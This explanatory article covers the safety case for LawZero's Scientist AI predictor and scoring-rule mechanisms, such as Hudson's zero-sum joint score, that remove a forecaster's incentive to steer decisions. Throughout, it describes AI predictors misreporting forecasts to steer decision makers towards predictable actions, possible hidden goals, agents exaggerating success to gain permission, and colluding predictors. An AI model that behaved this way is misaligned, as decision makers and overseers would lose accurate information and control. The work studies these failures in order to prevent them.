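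Measuring R_shell would also be hard. A random network almost never predicts as well as a trained one, so researchers can't estimate the fraction of good predictors that are dangerous just by sampling random networks. They could instead search for dangerous predictors in a band. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

### Could goals arise by accident?

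The rarity of dangerous predictors gives little protection by itself. Bengio illustrates this kind of rarity with Go, where perhaps one move in a hundred is good and a player needs about a hundred good moves in a row, so the chance of winning with random moves is about 10⁻²⁰⁰. Computers still learn to win because their training rewards winning. The safety argument therefore depends heavily on C_bad and on the claim that nothing in training favours dangerous predictors.

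Consequence-invariant training removes the obvious reason a predictor might develop a stake in outcomes, which is being rewarded for its effects on the world. Training could still favour such a stake by accident. To forecast the behaviour of fraudsters or generals, a predictor has to work out what someone with their aims would do next, so training will favour networks that are good at this kind of planning. Whether those networks are also more likely to plan towards goals of their own is an empirical question. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes testing whether, among networks with similar training penalties, the quantities that guide training, such as gradients, also predict which networks are dangerous.

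Training might produce a network with a hidden internal goal. LawZero's researchers argue that such a network could cause harm only by underestimating danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way, and that training penalizes every such error, whatever its cause. The penalty would be small, though, if the network misjudged danger only in rare situations. The researchers therefore require enough safety questions in the training, but they can't list every situation in advance.

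A commenter on *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, a LessWrong post about the 2025 proposal, objected to its statement that the Scientist AI has "no situational awareness and no persistent goals". The commenter thought a sufficiently powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself. In the commenter's view, something equivalent to persistent goals could then arise wherever the system's picture of the world failed to match reality, even if the system had no hidden goals and never made an inaccurate prediction.

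The 2026 version accepts the point about self-knowledge, since the predictor has to model its own answers and their effects. LawZero generally responds to worries about goals by arguing that scattered mistakes are harmless unless they happen to combine into a plan. But the example of the marker on the number line supports the commenter, because a predictor there can pursue a target without making any false forecasts, and only the symmetry condition counts against it.

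Even if the claims about C_bad are wrong, the finished system is safe if training comes close enough to the posterior and the posterior would be safe to deploy with the outer program filtering its answers. This result doesn't cover dangerous predictors that might appear partway through training. Checking each answer separately also isn't enough to show that the system is safe. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, the odds of harm would rise about 22,000-fold.

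### What the safety case excludes

The theorem covers only dangers that come from the predictor's own hidden goals. It leaves out errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, and agents that developers build on top of the predictor. It also applies only to a single predictor, so it doesn't show that several interacting predictors would remain safe.

The definition of "dangerous" has a less obvious gap. The theorem measures harm by the posterior's estimate, because nobody knows the true probabilities. If the data contain no hint that a certain kind of forecast can start a panic, a predictor whose forecast starts one still counts as safe.

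Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version might refuse all questions about the behaviour of agents to prevent misuse. Taken literally, this would exclude much of what people want from an oracle. Whether a bank will suffer a run, for example, depends on what its depositors do.

A common objection is that agents will outcompete such a system. LawZero's researchers reply that the outer program can search databases or run simulations and pass the results to the predictor, as long as nobody trains the predictor on the effects of its answers. They leave the safety of a full agent built this way to future work.

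### What exists so far

Neither of LawZero's two 2026 papers reports an experiment. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. The July paper lists what still has to be tested or developed, including the rewriting of the data, the assumptions about meaning and the efficient approximation of the posterior. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA and said the resources would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

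Be Giant reported that, as of November 2026, LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a monitor that blocks risky actions by other AI systems. Adapting an existing language model would be quicker, but the safety case requires a predictor trained only on rewritten data. LawZero's researchers would accept experiments with adapted models as evidence about the approach, but would not accept an adapted model as the finished design.

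Even a finished Scientist AI would not suit a council that wanted to pay its forecasters by how their predictions turned out, because consequence-invariant training rules out using those results to decide which predictor to keep.

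## Why does asking one predictor about each action fail?

A council that pays a forecaster for accuracy has to account for the forecaster's influence on the outcome. Asking about each action separately removes part of that influence. If a forecast can affect flooding only by changing what the council does, it can't change the chance of a flood once the council has built a barrier. But the forecaster still influences which action the council takes, and the council can score only the forecast for that action.

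### Why conditioning helps

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of an epidemic. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above one half. In this simplified world, the outbreak is certain without distancing and never happens with it. No single forecast is correct, as with the council that builds its barrier only if the forecast is above 10%. But the pair "100% without distancing, 0% with it" is correct whatever the officials do after reading it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly projects global temperatures separately for each emissions scenario.

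The argument is easiest to see in a causal diagram, where an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it directly affects. Here the forecast affects the action and the action affects the outcome:

forecast → action → outcome.

The outcome is "d-separated" from the forecast, given the action, if holding the action fixed blocks every path between them. In that case

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where Y is the outcome, A is the action and do(F) means that somebody announces the forecast F. The announcement has dropped out of the right-hand side. For any one action, the predictor is therefore aiming at a fixed target, as with tomorrow's rain.

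This fails if the forecast can also affect the outcome by a path that doesn't go through the officials' action. Suppose that people who hear "100% without distancing" stay at home even though the officials do nothing. The outbreak never happens, so the forecast for "no distancing" turns out false because people heard it. Boeken and colleagues prove that d-separation is necessary as well as sufficient when only the diagram is known. If an unblocked path remains, some world that fits the diagram has no correct forecast.

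One remedy is to add the public's reaction to the conditions and ask for a forecast for each combination of policy and reaction, but the list soon gets long. For the crowdfunding campaign, it would have to cover every pattern of pledges, and each forecast would be trivial because the pledges decide the result. Conditional forecasts suit a council that reads them in private, or whose own decision matters far more than anyone else's reaction. They also require that nothing else influences both the decision and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues concede that their condition may be hard to justify in practice.

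### A lie that nobody tests

Even when the condition holds, the predictor can gain by lying. The standard example comes from Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), and Hudson uses it to introduce the problem. A decision maker wants a project to succeed and can take one of two actions. Action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25. The decision maker follows the "max" rule, taking the action with the higher forecast probability of success, and then scores the forecast for that action.

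| Report for action 1 | Report for action 2 | Action taken | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.693 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2 | −0.562 | −0.19 |

An honest predictor's expected log score is ln 0.5 = −0.693. If it understates action 1's chance of success as 0.2, the decision maker takes action 2, and its expected score rises to 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562. The score is higher because action 2 is fairly likely to fail, so its outcome is easier to predict than action 1's.

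The only false forecast is for action 1, which nobody takes. The forecast for action 2 is accurate, so an auditor who compared past forecasts with results would find the predictor well calibrated, even though the decision maker succeeds half as often as they could.

The incentive does no harm when the best action is also the most predictable. In the original flood example, an honest forecast leads the council to build, and the 5% chance of a flood with the barrier is much easier to score well on than the 40% chance without it. But suppose that in a wetter year the town is certain to flood without the barrier and has a 30% chance of flooding with it. The council should still build. If the predictor reports a 95% risk with the barrier, building appears to cost 10.5 million euros and doing nothing costs 10 million, so the council does nothing. The predictor then gets a perfect score because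 the town floods as forecast.

The incentive to recommend a bad but predictable action can grow with the number of possible outcomes of the best action. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) considers a best action that leads to one of m outcomes with equal probability and an alternative that always leads to the same bad outcome. Under the paper's version of the Brier score, an honest forecast scores 1/m on average for the best action and 1 for the alternative. With ten outcomes, the predictor's expected score is ten times as high if it recommends the alternative.

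Paying only for improvements on an earlier forecast doesn't solve the problem either. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option, the decision maker takes the best-looking one, and bets on the others are void. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. An expert thinks A's true figure is 70% and agrees about B. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because B's forecast needed no correction. If the expert instead corrects A's forecast to 70% but pushes B's below that, the manager hires A and the expert earns a reward for the correction, averaging about 0.02 under the log score. The expert therefore gains by steering the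 manager towards the option whose forecast the expert can improve, even though in this case it is the less predictable one.

### The impossibility theorem

With one predictor, a scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper if every best report leads to the best action and is truthful about it, and lying about the other actions brings no gain. Othman and Sandholm proved, as Hudson states their theorem, that no symmetric scoring rule has this property when the decision maker follows the max rule, so switching to a different symmetric rule does not avoid the problem.

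A symmetric scoring rule, such as the Brier or log score, gives the same score when the outcomes are relabelled, so the score does not depend on which outcome the decision maker prefers.

With two outcomes, an honest predictor's expected score is a convex function of the true probability of success. If the scoring rule is symmetric, the two halves of this curve are mirror images, so its lowest point is at 0.5. To make the predictor favour the best action every time, the curve would have to rise all the way from 0 to 1, which a symmetric curve can't do. A predictor scored by a symmetric rule will therefore always prefer an action with a 25% chance of success to one with 50%.

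Under an asymmetric scoring rule, an honest predictor's expected payment can rise steadily as the chance of success goes from 0 to 1. For instance, the decision maker could pay 2p − p² after a success and charge p² after a failure, where p is the forecast for the action taken. An honest predictor's expected payment is then q², where q is the true chance of success. That is 0.25 for action 1 and 0.0625 for action 2, so the predictor does best by recommending action 1 and reporting its chance of success truthfully.

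The rule requires someone to specify which outcomes are good. That is easy for a project that either succeeds or fails, but much harder when the outcomes are all the ways a city might look in twenty years.

Under some decision rules other than the max rule, even the forecast for the chosen action can be false. Boeken and colleagues keep the same two success rates but suppose that the decision maker takes action 2 only if the forecast is at most 40% for action 1 and at least 40% for action 2. If the predictor reports 40% for both, the decision maker takes action 2, which really succeeds 25% of the time. The false forecast for action 2 is then scored against the actual outcome, but the predictor still expects a Brier score of −0.21, better than the −0.25 it expects from honest forecasts. Few people would decide this way, but Boeken and colleagues show that no ordinary scoring rule keeps the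 forecast for the chosen action honest for every way of deciding.

### Taking every action some of the time

If the lie pays because nobody tests it, one remedy is to give every action some chance of being tested. Chen and colleagues have the decision maker choose at random, usually taking the best-looking action but sometimes another. The predictor receives

s(pₐ, y) / dₐ,

where s is any strictly proper score, pₐ is the forecast for the action taken, y is the outcome and dₐ is the probability with which the decision maker took that action.

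The predictor's expected payment is a sum over actions. In each term, the chance dₐ of taking the action cancels the 1/dₐ in the score, so the total is the sum of the ordinary expected scores for every action, as if the decision maker were certain to test them all. The predictor can no longer raise this total by influencing the decision, so it does best by reporting every forecast truthfully.

Suppose the decision maker takes the better-looking action 99% of the time. In the example, honest predictions now score −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255 on average. Understating action 1's probability as 0.2 lowers the total to −1.479, although it still leads to action 2 in 99 cases out of 100.

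Reweighting the scores matters as much as randomizing the decisions. Boeken and colleagues tested their odd decision rule with a third of the decisions made at random but without reweighting the scores. Reporting 40% for both actions still scored better than reporting honestly, at about −0.22 compared with −0.24.

This is the most informative of the single-predictor repairs because it yields a full probability distribution for every action. Chen and colleagues also prove that getting these distributions requires some randomness in the choice of action. If an action has no chance of being chosen, two experts who disagree only about that action will always see the same evidence, so no payment can give both a strict incentive to report their own views.

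This method requires the decision maker to sometimes take the wrong action. It also gives rare actions huge scores. If the decision maker takes action 2 with probability 1% and it succeeds, the honest forecast of 25% scores 100 × ln 0.25, or about −139. As the probability of some action approaches zero, the decision maker's worst possible loss grows without limit.

A fixed budget therefore sets a minimum probability for each action. If the unweighted payment could reach 1,000 euros for any action and the budget is 50,000, every action needs a probability of at least 2%. With ten actions, the nine inferior ones have a combined probability of at least 18%. For the council in the original flood example, a 2% chance of leaving the town unprotected would cost 50,000 euros on average, since doing nothing costs 2.5 million more than building. That might be a fair price for an honest forecast, but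 the council would have to leave the barrier in the warehouse if the draw selected doing nothing.

Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone would actually choose at random when some options look worse. They write that it is "simply not credible behavior" for a manager to risk hiring the slower developer. If the predictor expects the decision maker to back out, the original incentive problem returns. The predictor can rule out any action by forecasting a catastrophe, whether or not it is true, because no sensible person would take the action to check. Hudson adds that people often don't know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that training a model this way takes more data as those probabilities shrink, because unlikely actions are rarely taken.

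### Giving the predictor a share in the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer keep the decision deterministic and change what the predictor earns. The predictor recommends an action, the decision maker takes it, and the payment is

c × u(y),

where u(y) is the decision maker's utility from the outcome and c is a positive constant. The action with the highest expected utility is now also the one with the highest expected payment. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to giving a consultant shares in the firm.

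If the predictor is rewarded only with shares, its expected reward depends only on which action it recommends, not on the accuracy of its forecasts. In the running example, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0, its expected reward is 0.5c for any pair of forecasts that ranks action 1 first, even "99% and 98%".

To learn the expected utility as well, the decision maker can sell the shares at a rising price. In the simplest version, a predictor that reports an expected utility of m receives m shares and pays m²/2 for them, so its payment is

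m × u(y) − m²/2.

The next small fraction of a share costs m per share. The predictor maximizes its expected profit by buying until that price equals the payout it expects from a share, so the amount it buys reveals that expectation. For action 1, it buys half a share and expects a profit of 0.125, compared with 0.031 for action 2. With two outcomes, this is the asymmetric rule above with its payoffs halved.

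Oesterheld and Conitzer then prove that if a payment rule for a single predictor always leads to the best recommendation, it can strictly reward honesty about the recommended action's expected utility, but not about any other feature of the forecast. Suppose two actions have the same expected utility, but the rule pays more for an honest forecast about one of them. If that action were made very slightly worse, the predictor would still recommend it, and the decision maker would get the inferior action.

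A guaranteed repair bill of 1 million euros and a 10% chance of a 10-million-euro flood have the same expected cost. The council would prepare for them differently, but a predictor paid in shares has no incentive to reveal which one to expect. Yes-or-no outcomes are an exception, because the expected utility determines the probability.

Oesterheld and Conitzer find that with several experts, a mechanism of this kind must not let anyone profit from the project's failure. That rules out short selling, the usual way for traders to bet against an asset they think is overpriced. The mechanism also generally pays experts whose information turns out to be worthless.

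Hudson mainly objects that the decision maker has to specify a utility function, which is often hard. The decision maker could partly avoid this by rating the outcome afterwards instead of writing the function down in advance. But the predictor then gains from anything that raises the rating, including changes to the person who gives it. Hudson notes that the method can fail when an outcome alters the decision maker's values or their ability to report honestly.

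I think this is a serious problem for an oracle in particular. Owning shares is unremarkable for a human consultant, whose influence is limited. But rewarding a far more capable predictor in this way gives it a stake in how the world turns out, which rewarding accuracy alone was meant to avoid.

### Adding a small reward for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues get somewhat more out of a single predictor by adding an accuracy score to the utility payment:

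u(y) + Δ × s(pₐ, y).

Both u and the strictly proper score s lie between 0 and 1, and a is the action that looks best on the reported forecasts. The first term rewards the right choice of action, and the second rewards a truthful forecast of everything that might follow from a, including details that don't affect its expected utility.

The accuracy bonus has to be "suitably scaled", meaning that the expected utilities of any two actions must differ by more than Δ, and the decision maker must know this before hearing the forecasts. The bonus can then never make up for recommending a worse action. In the running example the gap is 0.25, so any positive Δ below 0.25 works. With Δ = 0.2 and the Brier score shifted to run from 0 to 1, an honest predictor receives 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, while one that steers towards action 2 receives about 0.41.

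This doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem. They require a payment that works whatever the predictor believes, including when two actions are almost equally good. Boeken and colleagues assume such near-ties don't occur, which lets them pay the predictor a bonus for detail. The bonus shrinks towards zero as the guaranteed gap between the actions does.

The assumption is awkward because people often seek advice when they can't tell which option is better. Boeken and colleagues suggest that the assumption may be reasonable for a high-risk, high-reward choice, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. Even then, the decision maker might know that the stakes are high without knowing that the options' average outcomes are far apart.

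Suppose the decision maker sets Δ = 0.2 but is wrong about the gap. One action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, so its expected utility is 0.5. The other is certain to be worth 0.47. The predictor expects to earn 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 if it honestly recommends the first action, but 0.47 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.67 if the decision maker takes the second, because a certain outcome earns the full accuracy bonus. The predictor therefore gains by understating the value of the first action.

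The decision maker loses only 0.03 from that mistake, and the formula limits such losses. The bonus is never more than Δ, so the predictor can't gain by steering towards an action that is worse by more than Δ. A decision maker who can accept small losses could therefore set a small bonus without knowing the gap, although a tiny bonus gives the predictor little reason to work out the details. The formula still needs a utility function, so Hudson's objection applies here too.

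### When the predictor wants permission

Sometimes the predictor gains from the decision itself. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an AI agent that reports its chance of succeeding at a task, receives a proper score for the report, and also benefits from permission to proceed. A good approval rule separates the agents worth approving from the rest, but a sharp threshold gives agents below it a reason to exaggerate just enough to cross it. The paper proves that the best rule is never a straight-line function of the report, and therefore invites false reports, provided the agent doesn't value permission more than the score it would lose through the largest possible exaggeration. In the paper's example, approval is worthwhile above a 40% chance of success, and the agent values permission as much as 0.09 points of Brier score. If the threshold were 40%, any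 agent above 10% would claim to reach it, since exaggerating by 30 percentage points lowers its expected score by 0.3² = 0.09. Moving the threshold to 70% approves exactly the right agents, because only those above 40% benefit from claiming 70%. However, whoever sets the threshold must know how much the agent values permission, and can't tell from a report of 70% whether the true chance is 45% or 65%.

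### Scoring only the error

The predictor steers to reduce the part of the expected Brier loss that comes from uncertainty. The last repair, which Boeken and colleagues propose, targets this incentive by penalising only the part that comes from error, which they call the divergence between the forecast and the true distribution.

The decision maker doesn't know the true distribution, but can estimate the error by taking the action several times. If the forecast is f and the action succeeds in a fraction r of n trials, the penalty is

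(f − r)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The first term compares the forecast with the observed success rate. Even a perfect forecast usually differs slightly from that rate, and the second term corrects for this. With several actions, the decision maker averages these penalties, weighting each by how often they took that action.

If the predictor honestly reports a 50% chance of success for action 1, two trials produce exactly one success half the time, and the penalty is −0.25. Otherwise they produce two successes or none, and the penalty is +0.25, which makes the average zero. An honest report of 25% for action 2 also has an average penalty of zero, so the predictor gains nothing by steering the decision maker to the more predictable action.

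Without the correction, the incentive would return. The average penalty for an honest forecast would then be q(1 − q)/n, where q is the true probability and n is the number of trials. After ten trials that is 0.025 for action 1 and about 0.019 for action 2, so the predictor would again prefer action 2. The difference shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

Scoring the error has advantages over the other repairs. It needs no utility function and no knowledge of how likely each action was. It also works when a forecast affects the outcome by some route other than the action, as long as a correct forecast exists. The predictor minimises its expected penalty only by being truthful about the actions the decision maker takes, whatever the decision rule.

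But it gives the predictor no incentive to reveal the best action. Reporting 20% for action 1 and an honest 25% for action 2 has an expected penalty of zero, the same as complete honesty, so the predictor neither gains nor loses by lying. If the decision maker also takes every action some of the time, complete honesty becomes the only best report, but that brings back the problem of deliberately taking bad actions.

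The method also requires at least two trials of each action taken, with the same forecast and the same underlying chances. A hospital that treats hundreds of similar patients could run these trials, but a council deciding once whether to put up a flood barrier could not. The council would need some way to cancel the uncertainty from a single outcome. Hudson's zero-sum joint score does this by subtracting another predictor's score on the same outcome.

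## How does scoring predictors against each other remove the incentive to steer?

A predictor steers in order to shrink the uncertainty term in its expected Brier score, q(1 − q), where q is the event's true probability. But that term doesn't depend on the forecast, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same event. Subtracting predictor 2's expected score from predictor 1's removes it and leaves only the difference between their errors,

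(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

This is positive when predictor 1 is closer to the truth and negative when predictor 2 is. Steering the decision maker towards a more or less predictable action makes the task easier or harder for both predictors by the same amount, so neither gains by steering.

At the 2025 AAAI conference, Hudson presented a decision procedure based on this cancellation. With two or more predictors, the decision maker can always take the best action and get an honest forecast for it while using a symmetric scoring rule, which doesn't rank the outcomes. Othman and Sandholm had proved this impossible with one predictor.

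### The procedure

1. Each predictor gives a full forecast for every action under consideration, without seeing the other forecasts.
2. The decision maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast that anyone gave for it, and takes the action that then looks best.
3. The decision maker observes the outcome.
4. Each predictor receives its own score for that action, minus the average score of the others. Forecasts for the other actions earn nothing.

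With n predictors, the score of predictor i after action a and outcome y is

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ,ₐ, y) − (1/(n − 1)) × Σ s(pⱼ,ₐ, y),

where the sum runs over all the other predictors j, and s is any symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier or log score. The scores always add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum joint score. Hudson's 2024 preprint calls the decision rule in step 2 "optimistic".

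A human forecaster who expects to earn zero on average has little reason to take part. The decision maker can add a fixed fee, or any other amount that depends only on the other predictors' reports, because a predictor can't change that amount by changing its own forecast.

The theory assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities of the outcomes for each action, and so they all agree. Real forecasters seldom agree exactly, but this assumption makes it possible to calculate what each predictor gains or loses by lying. The theory also covers only equilibria, which are sets of reports where no predictor can raise its expected score by changing its own report alone.

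### What happens to the lies

In the earlier example, action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25. A single predictor gained by understating action 1's probability as 20%. The table shows what two predictors, A and B, expect from the joint score based on the log score. Each pair of percentages gives the forecasts for action 1 and action 2.

| A's forecasts | B's forecasts | Action taken | A's expected score | B's expected score |
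|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | 1 | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 60% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 60% | 2 | +0.253 | −0.253 |

In the second row, only A gives the earlier false forecast. The optimistic rule uses B's honest 50% for action 1 because it is more favourable than A's forecast. The decision maker therefore takes action 1, and A loses 0.223 because its false forecast is now scored.

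If both predictors tell this lie, the decision maker takes the worse action and the predictors tie at zero. This isn't an equilibrium, because either predictor can gain 0.223 by reporting the truth about action 1 instead, since one honest forecast is enough to get action 1 chosen.

The last two rows show exaggeration. Both predictors claim that action 2 succeeds 60% of the time, so the decision maker takes it. If A corrects its forecast to 25%, the decision maker still believes B's 60% and still takes action 2. A's forecast for the chosen action is now accurate, and A gains about 0.253.

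Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A predictor that wants the best score announces exactly 70%, so these patients get no extra care and 90% of them die. Asking for a conditional forecast doesn't help if there is only one predictor, because it can report a 90% risk without extra care and, say, 95% with it, and the unit withholds the care. If a second predictor honestly reports a 20% risk with extra care, the unit believes the more favourable figure and treats the patient, and the predictor that said 95% expects to lose by about 0.56 under the Brier score.

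### Why it works in general

Hudson's main theorem is that a zero-sum joint score combined with the optimistic rule is quasi-strictly proper. This means that in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action, every predictor is truthful about that action, and no predictor gains by lying about the others.

1. Every predictor expects exactly zero in equilibrium. A predictor that is honest about every action can't expect less than zero, since no rival's forecast has a higher expected score than the truth. If anyone expected more than zero, someone else would have to expect less, and that predictor would switch to honesty.
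2. No forecast makes any action look better than the best action really is. If one did, the decision maker would take an action that somebody had overrated. Another predictor could tell the truth about that action without changing the decision, because the inflated forecast would still be the one that counted. The honest predictor would then expect more than zero, which step 1 rules out.
3. No forecast makes the best action look worse than it is. If one did, another predictor could tell the truth about the best action. Nothing else looks better, by step 2, so the decision maker would take it, and the honest predictor would again expect more than zero.
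4. The decision maker therefore takes the best action. Each predictor's score for that action is an ordinary strictly proper score minus something it can't control, so it does best by telling the truth.

The subtraction works only with a suitable decision rule. Suppose the decision maker used the Brier score but believed the least favourable forecast for each action instead, and both predictors forecast that action 1 was certain to fail. If one predictor switched to the truth about action 1, nothing would change, because the decision maker would still believe the other's forecast. At best, the predictor could produce a tie by claiming that action 2 was certain to fail too. Under the optimistic rule, a predictor can't block an action by forecasting a catastrophe that would go untested because the action wasn't taken.

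The two predictors can't raise their combined score by colluding, since it is always zero. But if both understate action 1, each still has an expected score of zero, the same as if both had been honest. This collusion is unstable only because each predictor could raise its own score by deviating, and predictors that also had goals besides their scores might not deviate.

Joint scoring also removes only the incentive to influence outcomes through the forecasts themselves. Suppose everyone expects one candidate to win an election, but one predictor can bribe that candidate to drop out. It could forecast the rival's victory, pay the bribe and beat every other predictor. Joint scoring therefore doesn't replace the restriction that an oracle may only answer questions.

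Joint scoring depends heavily on the assumption that the predictors share the same knowledge. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a single predictor can be strictly rewarded only for revealing expected utility, and that the same limit applies to several experts if any of them might hold private information that overturns the others' advice. Joint scoring can get a full forecast of what might follow from the action without contradicting this result, because Hudson's predictors have no private information.

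### Forecasts for the actions nobody takes

Under the theorem, predictors have no reason to lie about untaken actions, but only a limited reason to be truthful about them. In the example, A could report 15% for action 2 instead of 25% with no effect, because the decision maker takes action 1 either way.

A large enough lie is still risky. If A's forecast for action 2 is bad enough, B can gain by raising its own forecast for action 2 to just over 50%. The decision maker then takes action 2, and B's forecast is wrong but A's is worse. If the true value is 25%, the log score makes any forecast for action 2 below about 8% unsafe for A, but forecasts anywhere from about 8% to 50% can occur in equilibrium. Under the Brier score, which penalizes confident mistakes less, even a forecast of 0% can occur.

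The range is narrower when an action could have an extremely good result. B can then make the action look best by shifting only a little probability to that result, while predicting everything else accurately.

Another decision rule makes honesty about every action the only equilibrium. If the predictors disagree about any actions, the decision maker takes one of those actions, and otherwise takes the best one. Suppose A and B both put action 2 at 10% when the true probability is 25%. B can switch to 25%, and the disagreement leads the decision maker to take action 2, which gives B an expected gain of 0.092 under the log score. In equilibrium the predictors therefore agree, and the decision maker takes the best action.

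I don't think anyone should use this rule. Suppose two predictors agree exactly that the flood risk is 5% with the barrier, but one puts the risk without it at 40.0% and the other at 40.1%. The council would have to leave the town unprotected to find out which was right. Hudson acknowledges that slight errors make the rule pick actions without regard to what the decision maker wants. The optimistic rule would normally still pick an action close to the best.

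Joint scoring makes randomising more practical. Chen and colleagues' method for a single predictor needs every action to have some chance of being chosen, including the terrible ones. With joint scoring, the decision maker can limit the randomising to actions they would accept if they knew the truth. A council willing to use either a steel barrier or sandbags could choose steel with 95% probability and sandbags with 5%, and never leave the town unprotected. Predictors would then have a strict incentive to be honest about both options.

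Hudson proves this for optimistic decision rules that meet three conditions. Making an action look better must not remove it from the draw, making an action look worse must not remove a different action, and changing the forecast for an action that stays out of the draw must not affect the odds of the other actions. In every equilibrium, the decision maker then chooses each action with the same probability as they would if they knew the truth.

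The decision maker also doesn't have to divide the scores by the exact probabilities, as in Chen and colleagues' method. Without that division, though, the incentive to report accurately is weak for unlikely actions. If the decision maker takes action 2 only 1% of the time, a predictor that reports 10% instead of 25% expects to lose about 0.0009. In theory any loss is enough to discourage misreporting, but one this small might have little effect on a learning system.

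One reason to want these extra forecasts is to train other AI systems. An AI that acts in the real world might propose several actions but can try only one, so its developers would have to rate the others by their predicted results. Hudson points out that if the predictor steered, the AI would learn to propose actions that are easy to predict instead of actions that people want.

### Averaging the forecasts

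The optimistic rule can be hard to follow. If one predictor puts the chance of success at 60% and another at 20%, few people would ignore the 20%. Hudson shows that with two predictors, the decision maker can average the forecasts for each action and choose the action with the best average. In a progress report on *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, the Manifund page for a grant that funded the work, Hudson says averaging makes the process much easier to implement with a human decision maker.

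The false agreements in the table still aren't equilibria. If both predictors understate action 1 as 20% and one switches to the truth, the average rises to 35%, which beats the 25% for action 2. If both claim 60% for action 2 and one corrects it to 25%, the average falls to 42.5%, and the decision maker switches to action 1, where the two predictors tie. The best way to exploit this exaggeration is to correct action 2 and also understate action 1, for example as 30%. Action 1 then averages 40%, so the decision maker still takes action 2 and the predictor gains the full 0.253.

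Averaging requires the decision maker's preferences to satisfy the independence axiom. A decision maker who prefers one gamble to another must still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportions. Anyone who maximises expected utility meets this condition.

With three or more predictors, averaging their reports can leave the decision maker stuck with the worse action. Suppose action 1 succeeds 90% of the time and action 2 succeeds 60% of the time, but all three predictors report 5% for action 1 and an honest 60% for action 2. If one predictor switches to the strongest reports it can make for action 1, which are 100% for action 1 and 0% for action 2, the averages are about 37% and 40%, and the decision maker still takes action 2. No predictor can gain by changing its report alone.

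Two predictors acting together can fix this. If both report the truth, action 1 averages about 62% and action 2 stays at 60%, so the decision maker takes action 1. Both honest predictors then gain, and the third loses. Hudson's preprint proves that averaging works for any number of predictors if groups can coordinate in this way. Coordination helps here because a coalition gains by exposing a lie, although collusion is usually a worry in schemes with several AIs.

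The decision maker can also pick one predictor at random and follow its forecasts. In the example with three predictors, a truthful one would be picked a third of the time and would gain each time it was. In equilibrium, all the predictors agree about the best action, so the decision maker takes that action whichever predictor is picked.

The preprint also has a rule that usually averages all the forecasts but occasionally leaves some out. In this example, occasionally leaving out just one of the three predictors would not solve the problem. An honest 90% averaged with a false 5% is 47.5%, still below 60%, and a predictor that understated action 2 to make up the difference would lose points almost every time. The rule must sometimes use only one predictor's forecasts.

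### Could another scoring rule do the same?

Several decision rules work with the zero-sum score, but Hudson proves that no other kind of symmetric joint score works for every consistent set of preferences the decision maker might have. A joint score is symmetric if relabelling the outcomes, actions or predictors changes nothing.

The theorem also requires the score to strictly reward honesty about whichever action the decision maker takes, even when the predictors aren't in equilibrium. Without this condition, someone could alter a zero-sum rule in situations that never arise in equilibrium, and the altered rule would still pass the test even though it was no longer zero-sum.

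Hudson concludes that incentives for honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers have to build in a zero-sum score. That seems right for systems scored only on accuracy. But the theorem doesn't cover asymmetric payments, such as shares in the decision maker's project.

### Too many actions to list

Conditional forecasts leave room for steering if the actions are described too vaguely. Hudson's example is a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant, without saying what they would order. A predictor could push the diner towards a cheap dish by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal, and so make the prediction come true. Similarly, the council's action "build a barrier" doesn't specify where, how high or by what date. Describing each action in detail solves this but may produce thousands of actions.

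The decision maker can search the possible actions by repeated halving. Suppose the council has 1,000 barrier designs. It splits them into two groups of 500 and asks what will happen if it continues the search in each group. It keeps the group with the better predicted outcome, splits that one and asks again. Ten comparisons are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, the number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of the number of actions.

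The proof works backwards from the last comparison. When only two designs remain, the council will pick the better one, by the main theorem. The predictors can foresee this, so an honest forecast for the previous group describes the best design in it, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier split, back to the first. The proof sets any extra reward to zero so that the predictors expect zero from every later comparison and have no stake in which way the search goes.

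Hudson then reduces the search to a single comparison. The council asks a predictor which design the council will choose, and scores that answer for accuracy in the ordinary way. Then it compares the named design with all the others as a group. If the named design isn't the best, the council will reject it and the predictor's answer will be wrong, so the predictor scores highest by naming the design that the council will keep after the comparison.

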